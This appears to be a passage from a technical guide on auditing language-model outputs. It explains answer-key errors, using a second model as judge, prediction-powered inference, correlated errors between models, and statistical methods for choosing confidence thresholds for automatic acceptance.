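Grading against an answer key can mark correct answers as wrong, as it did in Sánchez's audit. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Automatic matching against the key marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers and 12 of Claude Sonnet 5's as wrong. The researchers inspected all of these and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. They also dropped one question with a disputed answer for both models. DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%, with nine errors left, and Sonnet's rose from 88% to 91.9%, with eight left.

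Some of the correct answers had failed because they were worded differently from the key. In one case, the key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model gave the correct number, eight. The problem was larger in a second test, where DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about people's lives and another model compared them with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers overturned 15 of those 20 verdicts.

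Mistakes like these mostly produce false errors with high confidence scores, because most correct outputs have high scores. Suppose the key in the running example marks 1% of correct outputs in every band as wrong. This adds 693 false errors to the high band, 184 to the middle band and 70 to the low band. Apparent errors nearly double in the high band, from 700 to 1,393, but rise only from 3,000 to 3,070 in the low band. The model would look overconfident, and the organisation might raise its threshold and needlessly send thousands of correct outputs to review.

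Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers scored as wrong against the key. Their audit could therefore raise measured accuracy but never lower it, because it could not find wrong answers scored as correct. The sample was also small, with fewer than ten real errors per model. An organisation can recheck every apparent error in its high-confidence band, as they did, but it should also recheck a random sample of the outputs scored as correct.

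Answer keys built from past approvals need particular care. At an 80% catch rate, reviewers approve 320 wrong values in the middle band each month. If these values go into the key, a new model that repeats them will get credit, and one that reads the documents correctly will appear to make high-confidence errors.

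## Using a second model to extend the human audit

Human checks are expensive, so organisations often have a second model judge the first model's outputs, passing each one or flagging it as wrong. Its verdicts can help people decide which accepted outputs to review. An audit can also combine many machine verdicts with a few human ones to estimate an error rate.

### Flagging suspect outputs

Suppose a judging model examines all 70,000 outputs in the high band of the running example. It flags 80% of the wrong outputs (560 of 700) and 2% of the correct ones (1,386 of 69,300). People who review the 1,946 flagged outputs find 560 errors, a rate of 29%. A random sample of the same size from this band would contain about 19 errors, or 1%. After people correct the 560 errors, 140 remain among the 68,054 outputs that the model did not flag.

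The share of outputs the judge flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. The judge flags 2.8% of the band, almost three times the true rate of 1%. Counting only the confirmed errors gives 0.8%, which is too low because it leaves out the errors the judge missed. Estimating how many it missed requires checking some of the outputs it passed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to correct machine verdicts with a small human sample. The method can be applied to the high-confidence band.

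1. Average the judge's verdicts over all outputs, counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. The judge flags 1,946 of 70,000 outputs, or 2.78%.
2. Have people check a random sample from the same band, and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose they find 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. The judge flagged 28 of the 1,000, made up of 8 errors and 20 correct outputs. On average, its verdicts are too high by (28 − 10)/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.
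3. Subtract this average error from the judge's overall figure. The estimate is 2.78% − 1.80% = 0.98%.

As a formula,

ê = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ (ŷ_j − y_j)

where p̂ is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, m is the number of human checks, and ŷ_j and y_j are the judge's and the human verdict on output j.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. The judge's mean error in a random sample is, on average, the same as its mean error in the whole band, so subtracting it removes the bias. The auditors need a random sample and correct human verdicts, but they don't have to know how often the judge misses errors or raises false alarms.

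### When the correction adds noise

In this example, the machine verdicts make the estimate less precise. The 1,000 human checks alone give an error rate of 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. With prediction-powered inference, the standard error is 0.46 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which in this notation is

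Var(ê) = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − e)²]/m

Here e is the true error rate, p is the share of outputs the judge flags, d is the share on which the judge differs from a correct human verdict, and n is the number of outputs with only a machine verdict. An estimate from human checks alone has a variance of e(1 − e)/m. With tens of thousands of machine verdicts, the first term hardly matters. The method then helps only if d is less than about e, meaning that the judge disagrees with people on fewer outputs than the first model gets wrong.

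The judge in the example disagrees with people on 2.2% of outputs, more than twice the error rate. Most of the disagreements are false alarms, because the band has 99 correct outputs for every wrong one. A judge that catches 80% of errors would have to flag less than about 0.8% of correct outputs to help. If it flagged only 0.2%, the standard error would fall to 0.20 points, and 1,000 human checks would be as precise as about 2,500 without the judge. In the low band, where 30% of outputs are wrong, even the original judge would make 1,000 human checks as precise as nearly 3,000 without it.

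A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the machine verdicts a weight λ:

ê = ȳ + λ × (p̂ − p̂_s)

where ȳ is the error rate that people found in the sample and p̂_s is the share of the sample that the judge flagged. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method. In simulations reported in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. The best weight in the high band is 0.29, which lowers the standard error to 0.28 points and makes 1,000 checks worth about 1,290.

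The tuned estimate is at least as precise as human checks alone when samples are large, but it can be less precise when they are small, because auditors also have to estimate the weight. In the high band, the weight would depend largely on the roughly eight errors that both the judge and the people found.

The gain depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, a level that makes human checks worth about 1.5 times as much. The judge in the example reaches only 0.22. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the tuned method on human preferences between model answers, with 100 to 500 human labels, and found only a marginal improvement because the correlation was weak. The method did better in a variant that first identified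 the comparisons where the judge was likely to agree with people.

Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between chatbots, with human verdicts on a random 10%. In some cases, the 90% intervals from uncorrected machine verdicts missed the true value in all 1,000 trials. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section. Chen and colleagues didn't test human labels alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so adding machine verdicts apparently saved no human labeling in this test.

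Rare errors cause a further problem. Even with the better judge, which flags only 0.2% of correct outputs, a sample of 1,000 contains on average two errors that the judge missed, and about one sample in seven contains none. In those samples, the correction leaves out the judge's misses, and the calculated standard error is too small.

### Why an accurate judge may save no human checks

Choi and colleagues tested how often a judge model would reduce the number of human labels needed. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of target and judge on each of two multiple-choice tests. The judge saw the question, the options and the chosen answer. The tests produced 413,562 usable verdicts on MMLU-Pro and 55,971 on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

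Using a second model as a judge saves human labels if measuring its error rates and correcting its verdicts takes fewer labels than a simple random audit of equal precision. The judge saved labels in 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. In the best case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B with 89% accuracy, and the random audit would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the audit using the judge. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as the random audit.

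An accuracy of 84% is only about 3.5 points better than a judge would get by passing every answer, because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. A better measure of a judge is the gap between the share of correct answers it passes and the share of wrong ones it passes. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as judge passed 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones. In the high band of the running example, passing everything would be 99% accurate and catch no errors, while the judge that catches 560 of the 700 errors is only 97.8% accurate.

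Machine verdicts also cost money. For the six favourable pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before the judge becomes cheaper. The break-even costs were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At one dollar per human check, the judge would be cheaper in four of the 56 pairs.

Even these figures assume the best possible mix of calibration cases, which are outputs already known to be correct or wrong. They also leave out the work of finding those cases. In the high band, people would have to check about 10,000 random outputs to find 100 wrong ones. Those checks alone would measure the error rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

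In another respect, the comparison understates how useful the judges are, because it uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Chen and colleagues show to be less precise than prediction-powered inference. A judge that passes 97% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, for example, would be about 84% accurate on GPT-5.5's answers. Under the Rogan–Gladen correction, it would need more than four times as many human labels as a random audit, even with ideal calibration cases. With the tuned method and an ordinary random sample, it would need about 15% fewer labels than a random audit. Although only 6 of the 56 pairs succeeded in the comparison, the judges in the other 50 may therefore still provide useful information, but a weak judge saves few labels.

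### Reusing the judge's error rates between audits

Amazon has used the Rogan–Gladen approach so that people can audit its product catalogue less often. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes a cycle that begins with a human audit of random products. This audit measures the share of defective products that an existing classifier flags, s, and the share of sound products that it flags, f. Until the next audit, only the classifier checks the catalogue, and the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the share it flags into an estimated defect rate. The estimate weights each product by a measure of customer attention, such as page visits, so an error on a popular page counts for more.

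Tests of the method used simulated catalogues of a million products, in which 10% to 30% were defective at baseline. Uncorrected classifier counts overstated the weighted rate by up to 350%. The best corrected version takes the median of the estimates from many classifier thresholds. Its average error was less than about 6% of the true rate, even when the classifier caught only half of the defects.

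The method relies on s and f staying the same between audits. Suppose an organisation applies it to the high band with s at 80% and f at 2%. The first model then changes, its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the judge catches only 40% of the new mix of errors. The judge flags 2.76% of outputs, almost the same as before, so the corrected estimate stays at about 1%. If instead the error rate stays at 1% but an unfamiliar layout raises f from 2% to 3%, the estimate rises to 2.3%.

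Sadinle and colleagues plan to start with short cycles, such as a month, and lengthen them if repeated audits find no change in s and f. This would be a weak safeguard in the high band. A baseline audit of 1,000 outputs contains about ten errors, and if the judge catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 44% to 97%. Audits of this size would often miss a large drop in the catch rate. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that s and f stay the same between audits, but it requires people to check a new random sample each time, so the organisation can't skip the human audit.

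### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Recent studies find that models share errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent, which makes agreement between two models weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If errors were independent, and two models each misread 1% of fields without the second seeing the first's answer, both would be wrong on only one field in 10,000, and they might not give the same wrong value.

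In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers in pairs with a known preference. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

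Correlated errors reduce the evidence from a panel of judges, just as clustered errors reduce the evidence from a sample of fields. The three leading models count as only 1.4 independent judges when their number is divided by the design effect. A panel of ten, made by giving five smaller open models two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and counts as about 3.5 independent judges. An audit should therefore not count ten machine verdicts on one output as ten independent checks.

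Choosing a judge from another company didn't help. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading and smaller models (0.07), but the smaller models were also much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models contained more independent information than the three leading models, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three.

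Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong key. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the key's answers barely affected the correlation in the ten-judge panel. This is less reassuring for the leading models, which have so few apparent errors that a few mistakes in the key could account for a large share of them.

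Two other studies compared the number of shared wrong answers with the number expected by chance. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult four-option science questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong option. The number expected by chance accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

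*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests models that grade texts against written criteria, using 5,003 text-criterion pairs rated by humans. Two of the models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return only probabilities for the permitted answers. For each, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and counted how often three language models gave the same wrong rating. The chance baseline is how often each language model gives that rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating.

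| Comparison | Cases | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions both got wrong | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions both got wrong | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions both got wrong | 6 (50%) | 27% |
| Three language models on Jev's most confident errors | 252 verdicts | 242 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
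| Three language models on the Decider's most confident errors | 252 verdicts | 218 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Ding's comparison is exploratory and very small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some of the questions may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. The grading study is larger and closer to an audit of accepted outputs, since it covers high-confidence errors. For Jev, repeated errors were most common in the highest confidence band in all seven datasets. A second model therefore tends to miss the same errors that a confidence threshold lets through.

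Disputed ratings explain part of this. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. An invoice total usually has one right answer, so models may share fewer errors there than when grading essays or conversations. None of the three studies tested document fields, so an invoice audit shouldn't rely on their percentages.

Shared errors also limit how much a second model can improve accuracy as a fallback. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated workflows that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, workflows using the cheaper language models were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Their main benefit was lower cost, often less than half that of the best language model.

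### Human checks among outputs that both models pass

Agreement between the two models can help decide which outputs people review first, and disagreement is a good reason to send an accepted output to review. But agreement can't show that an output is correct, and its value as evidence depends on how many of the first model's confident errors the second model catches.

In the running example, a judge that catches 80% of the errors lowers the error rate among passed outputs from 1% to 0.21%. If the judge shares most of the first model's mistakes and catches only 10%, the rate is 0.92%. With the same rate of false alarms, the judge passes 97.2% of the band in the first case and 97.9% in the second, so the share it passes is a weak indicator of its catch rate. A catch rate measured in the review queue doesn't show which case applies, because the judge may spot low-confidence errors more easily.

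Human checks of a random sample of passed outputs can show how many errors the judge misses. In 1,000 checks, auditors would expect to find about two errors with the better judge and about nine with the worse one. If people also review everything the judge flags, stratified estimation can combine both sets of results.

With the better judge, this plan takes 1,946 + 1,000 = 2,946 human checks, finds about 562 errors and gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points for the whole band. The same number of random checks would find about 29 errors and give a standard error of 0.18 points. If the auditors find no errors in the 1,000 passed outputs they check, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all passed outputs is below 0.3%. They can't check fewer than 1,000 just because a third model also passes the outputs, unless they have measured how often it catches errors that the other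 two miss.

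## Choosing a threshold that limits error

An audit measures how often accepted outputs are wrong at the current threshold. To choose a threshold, an organisation has to compare the error rates at several thresholds and weigh them against the cost of review.

### Error against coverage

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs against coverage, with one point for each threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the point to the right along the curve. The table gives five points for the running example. As before, the top 60,000 outputs have a 0.5% error rate and the next 10,000 have a 4% error rate. Errors are spread evenly through the middle band.

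| Coverage | Wrong outputs accepted | Error rate, all accepted | Error rate, newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 700 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 80% | 1,500 | 1.9% | 8% |
| 90% | 2,300 | 2.6% | 8% |
| 100% | 5,300 | 5.3% | 30% |

At full coverage, the curve always ends at the overall error rate, which is 5.3% here. If the confidence score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at that rate. A perfect score would rank every correct output above every wrong one, so the curve would stay at zero up to 94.7% coverage.

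If the accepted outputs have an average error rate r, the next ones have an error rate m, and coverage is C, the slope of the curve is (m − r)/C. The curve rises whenever the next outputs are worse than the average so far, but slowly, because they are averaged with all the earlier ones. At 80% coverage the average error rate is 1.9%, although the last outputs accepted were wrong 8% of the time.

The left end of a measured curve is unreliable. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the point at 5% coverage is calculated from only 50, so a single error moves it by two percentage points. Lonkar suggests also reporting the area under the curve. Because this area averages over many coverage levels that the organisation would never use, it is better to compare two scores using the part of the curve near the intended error limit.

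### Comparing the cost of errors and reviews

Suppose an output has probability e of being wrong, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the output still has probability r_H of being wrong after review. Accepting it has an expected cost of eL. Reviewing it costs c + r_H L. Accepting is at least as cheap when eL ≤ c + r_H L, or

e ≤ r_H + c/L

This is the cost rule that Lonkar derives, written in terms of the chance of error. The remaining risk r_H is rarely a constant. If reviewers catch a share s of errors and never change a correct output, then r_H = (1 − s)e, and the rule becomes

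e ≤ c/(sL)

Suppose a review costs $0.50, an error costs $20, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The break-even error rate is 0.50/(0.8 × 20), or 3.1%. The 10,000 lowest-scoring outputs in the high band have a 4% error rate, so they should go to review. Accepting them costs 400 × $20 = $8,000 a month. Reviewing them costs $5,000, plus $1,600 for the 80 errors that reviewers miss. Someone who compared only the high band's average error rate of 1% with the break-even rate would have accepted these outputs without review.

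The total monthly costs show the same result.

| Coverage | Errors accepted | Reviews | Errors missed in review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $46,000 |
| 70% | $14,000 | $15,000 | $18,400 | $47,400 |
| 80% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $15,200 | $55,200 |
| 90% | $46,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $63,000 |
| 100% | $106,000 | $0 | $0 | $106,000 |

False corrections can reverse the decision. If reviewers also change a share f of correct outputs, and each change puts a wrong value in place of a right one, the rule is

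e ≤ (c/L + f)/(s + f)

With f at 1%, the break-even rate rises from 3.1% to 4.3%, and accepting the 10,000 outputs becomes slightly cheaper than reviewing them. The break-even rate can't fall below f/(s + f), here 1.2%, however costly errors are. Below that rate, these reviewers would introduce more errors than they remove, so the organisation needs a more careful check.

The rule requires a probability of error. Raw confidence scores may be poorly calibrated, so it is safer to use the error rate found by randomly auditing outputs within a narrow confidence band.

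### When reviewers can't check everything

At 60% coverage, people have to review 40,000 outputs a month. If they have time for only 30,000, they should start with the reviews that save the most. If there are no false corrections, reviewing an output saves s × e × L − c on average, which is $4.30 in the low band, $0.78 in the middle band, and $0.14 for the lowest-scoring part of the high band. Dropping that last group costs $1,400 a month. If capacity fell to 20,000, half of the middle band would also go unreviewed, which would cost another $7,800 a month. The organisation could therefore pay up to $0.78 more than the usual $0.50 for each of those middle-band reviews without losing money.

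When errors differ in cost, a single confidence threshold does not put the most useful reviews first. Reviewing a payment amount that has a 2% chance of error and would lose $200 if wrong saves an average of $3.20, before the cost of review. Reviewing a product description that has an 8% chance of error and would lose $20 if wrong saves $1.28. The payment amount should therefore be reviewed first, even though it is more likely to be correct. If some reviews take longer than others, the organisation should rank outputs by the saving per minute of review.

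Lonkar chooses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, subject to a limit on review work and separate limits on errors in critical fields. Sometimes no threshold meets all the limits. With 20,000 reviews, the error rate among accepted outputs in the running example is 1.9%, so the system can't meet a limit of 1%. Under Lonkar's rules, it then doesn't qualify for automatic acceptance, and nobody may relax the limit after seeing the test results. The organisation can hire reviewers, send fewer documents through the system or improve the model. Asking the same reviewers to work faster would probably lower their catch rate.

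### Why a threshold can miss its target on new outputs

A common way to set a threshold is to test many on labelled outputs and keep the loosest one with an observed error rate at or below the target. This favours thresholds whose observed error rates are low by chance. Suppose the target is 1% and a threshold has a true error rate of 1.2%. In 1,000 accepted outputs, auditors would find ten errors or fewer about 35% of the time, and the threshold would pass. Even a threshold with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. The more thresholds the organisation tries, the more likely it is to pick one that is too loose.

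*DelistBench* used this method to decide which of its corporate-event records to accept. A statistical model estimated each record's risk of error from the language model's confidence, the number of citations and other features. For each of five systems, the researchers chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate among accepted records at or below 5% on a set of 300 records, then applied it to 300 others. On the new set, the error rate with GPT-5.6 Luna was 6.8% (12 of 177 accepted records). With the other four systems, the rate was between 1.2% and 3.7%.

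One miss among five systems doesn't show that the method is badly biased. If GPT-5.6 Luna's true error rate were exactly 5%, 177 accepted records would still contain 12 or more errors about 18% of the time. The four successes are also weak evidence, because none of the systems accepted enough records with few enough errors to establish a rate below 5%. Even the best result, one error in 83 accepted records, has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.6%.

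### Learn then Test, step by step

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a threshold with a known chance of failure. The method has six steps when applied to automatic acceptance.

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the highest acceptable chance, δ, of choosing a threshold that exceeds it.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before seeing any verdicts.
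3. Draw a random sample of outputs and obtain reference verdicts on them.
4. For the strictest threshold, count the sampled outputs that it would accept and the errors among them. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate at confidence 1 − δ.
5. If the limit is no higher than α, the threshold passes. Test the next one in the same way, and stop at the first failure.
6. Use the loosest threshold that passed. If the first one failed, accept nothing automatically.

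Suppose an organisation wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 2%, and checks 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. For the table, we assume that the sample contains errors in the same proportion as the running example.

| Coverage at the threshold | Sampled outputs accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Exact 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | Pass |
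| 70% | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% | Pass |
| 80% | 800 | 15 | 1.9% | 2.9% | Fail, stop |
| 90% | 900 | 23 | 2.6% | | Not tested |

The organisation accepts 70% of outputs. The true error rate at 80% coverage is also below 2%, but 15 errors in 800 outputs are too many to establish this. A larger sample might establish it. No sample could certify a limit of 1% at 70% coverage, because the true error rate there is exactly 1%.

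The method tests several thresholds at 95% confidence without correcting for the number of tests. This is valid because the scan can select a threshold with a true error rate above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. Since the organisation fixed the list in advance, this is one particular threshold, and its chance of passing is at most δ. Someone who tests all the thresholds and then picks the loosest that passed needs a correction. With 20 candidates and an allowed 5% chance of failure overall, a simple correction is to test each one at 0.25%.

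This argument holds even if stricter thresholds don't have lower error rates, but the scan can then stop too early. Suppose a faulty template causes 300 errors among the 10,000 outputs with the highest scores. A threshold that accepts only those outputs has a 3% error rate and fails a 2% limit. The scan then stops at once, although the threshold at 70% coverage has an error rate of 1%. To avoid this, the scan can start at several points on the list, with δ divided among them. The strictest candidate also needs at least 149 sampled outputs to pass a 2% limit at 95% confidence, even if none is wrong.

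The calculation assumes that the checked outputs are drawn independently from the outputs the threshold will apply to. If errors cluster within documents, the auditors have to account for that. If the inputs or the model later change, the certificate no longer applies.

### How many labels each bound needs

The choice of upper limit has a large effect on the cost. For a threshold with n checked outputs above it, Hoeffding's bound is

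observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

If the sample contains no errors, Hoeffding's bound on the error rate falls below 1% at 95% confidence when n is at least ln 20/(2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 labels. The exact binomial bound needs only 299. For a given sample size, Hoeffding's formula adds the same margin whether errors are rare or make up half the outputs, although the observed rate varies much less when errors are rare.

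*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares Hoeffding's bound with two that adapt to the data. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance. The betting method, e-CRC, starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each checked output that the error rate is below the limit. Correct outputs increase the stake, and errors reduce it. The threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ, because the chance of this happening is at most δ when the true error rate is at or above the limit.

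| Method | Labels needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, no errors found |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 299 |
| Betting, with Kotte's cap on each wager | at least 602 |
| Empirical Bernstein, Kotte's version | 862 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | about 15,000 |

An organisation that judges each output as right or wrong should use the exact binomial bound, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do for an image classifier that may decline to answer. The other methods are useful for losses that can take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of a document's fields that are wrong.

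### Controlling the average with conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee. The method chooses the loosest setting that satisfies

(total loss in the sample + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss that one output can cause. In effect, it adds one imaginary output with the worst possible result. The expected loss on the next output is then at most α. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this is an average over both the new output and the samples that the organisation might have drawn. A particular organisation draws one sample and uses one threshold, which can be worse than average.

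In an experiment on images of polyps in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed to 10%, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread roughly symmetrically, more than 40% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of that variation came from the test sets, which held only 781 images each. Learn then Test instead limits how often the chosen setting's true error rate exceeds the limit α.

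Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any output. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, because raising the threshold never adds errors to the accepted outputs. With 1,000 checked outputs and a limit of 1%, the rule allows up to nine accepted errors, which gives coverage of about 72% in the running example. But the 1% is a share of all outputs, so if the system accepted only 10% of them, one in ten accepted outputs could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

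The error rate among accepted outputs doesn't meet the condition. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that raising the threshold lowers the rate if it removes a wrong answer and raises it if it removes a correct one. If a threshold accepts 100 outputs, 5 of them wrong, a stricter threshold that removes 10 correct outputs raises the error rate from 5% to 5.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their original rule can fail by almost any amount when the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold increases.

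Researchers have tried to fix this by rewriting the target as a limit on average loss. Each accepted wrong output has a loss of 1 − α, each accepted correct output −α, and each withheld output 0. If the average loss is zero or less, the error rate among accepted outputs is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two general ways of making such a loss move in only one direction as the threshold changes. One replaces each output's loss with its worst value at any equally strict or stricter threshold. This is useless here because every correct output is withheld at some stricter threshold, which makes its worst loss 0. Correct outputs then can't offset errors, so no threshold can meet the target.

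The other way applies the same idea to the average loss, so a threshold passes only if all stricter ones pass too. Lin and Dong used this version with a 15% target. Error rates averaged 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones, and coverage was 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding-based method. But their guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and Hoeffding's bound is easy to beat for right-or-wrong verdicts.

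*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the average loss stays under control if the selection rule is stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one observation hardly changes the result. A loss that moves in only one direction ensures stability, but other problems may be stable too.

### A counterexample to a simpler rule

Linear Expectation Constraints, or LEC, is a simpler rule based on the same rewriting. It picks the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is no more than α times the number of accepted outputs. With a 20% limit, five accepted outputs must contain no errors, and ten may contain at most one. Its developers claimed that the rule keeps the error rate at or below the limit on average.

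In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) disprove the claim with an invented set of outputs. The most confident 10% are all correct, the next 10% are all wrong, the next 40% are all correct, and the last 40% are all wrong. They calculate LEC's average error rate among accepted outputs exactly, covering every possible division of 25 sampled outputs among the four groups, and get 20.8%, above the 20% limit.

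The excess is small, and the example uses a tiny sample with an odd pattern of errors. It shows that the rule lacks the claimed guarantee, but not how often the rule fails in practice. Wang and colleagues also tested LEC on three question-answering datasets with four models and five target error rates. The pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 settings, and in four of those the whole 95% interval for variation between data splits was above the target. Their replacement starts from a threshold shown to be safe on a separate sample and allows a limited expansion beyond it. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the more permissive version of this replacement in 51 of the 60 settings, though the two methods provide different guarantees.

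### The minimum share to withhold

Some error limits are unreachable without a lot of review, whatever the method. Suppose a share μ of all outputs is wrong, the limit is α, and the system accepts a share p. The accepted outputs can contribute at most αp to the errors. The withheld outputs can contribute at most 1 − p, if every one of them is wrong. Together they have to account for all the errors:

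μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the minimum share to withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In the running example, a 1% limit requires withholding at least (0.053 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 4.3% of outputs. Reaching that minimum would take a perfect confidence score, so that all of the roughly 4,343 withheld outputs were wrong. With the example's score, reaching the same error rate requires withholding 30%. The additional 25.7 percentage points come from imperfect ranking, which could be reduced with better confidence scores but not with more audit labels.

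Kotte proposes this calculation as a first check before anyone spends money on certification. If a model gets 80% of questions wrong and the error limit is 10%, people must handle at least 78% of the questions. If it gets 24% wrong, the minimum is 15.6%. A low minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the confidence score may still be poor.

Kotte then tested how often certification works in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. The six open models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, classifying inputs and extracting data in a fixed format. The error limits ranged from 5% to 20%, with an allowed 10% chance of failure. The method scanned thresholds from strict to loose, as in Learn then Test.

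| Bound | Combinations certified | Share of 716 | Above the limit on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 7.1% | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 10.1% | 0 |
| Betting | 80 | 11.2% | 0 |

Most failures had little to do with the choice of bound. On seven of the eight datasets, the average error was between 33% and 80%, far above the limits. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 combinations in which the loss varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Even with a much looser limit of 40%, the best bound certified only 28% of the name-finding combinations and 13% of the question-answering ones. Simple thresholds without a certificate exceeded their limits in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

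The certified thresholds were also more cautious than necessary. The betting method allows a 10% chance of failure, but only one of the 409 combinations it certified over five random splits exceeded its limit. A tighter bound that Kotte tested separately had 6 violations in 479 certified cases, still far below 10%.

Document processing probably resembles the data-extraction task most closely. The average loss on that task was only 3.3%, and the method could certify the model without withholding anything. But that loss gives partial credit for a record with some correct fields, so certifying that the average loss is low doesn't limit the share of records that contain an error.

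### Separate thresholds by class

A limit on average error can still allow most outputs in one class to be wrong. In *DelistBench*, discussed earlier, 44% to 71% of each system's accepted positive records were wrong. Each system had only 2 to 18 of these records, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the errors were clearly concentrated there. Across the five systems, positive records made up only 49 of the 781 accepted outputs but contained 28 of the 29 errors.

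Positive records were harder partly because an answer needed the right status, the exact date and the right reason to be scored correct, while for a negative record it only had to say that no delisting had taken place. The most accurate system, Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave the exact date for only 46% of positives.

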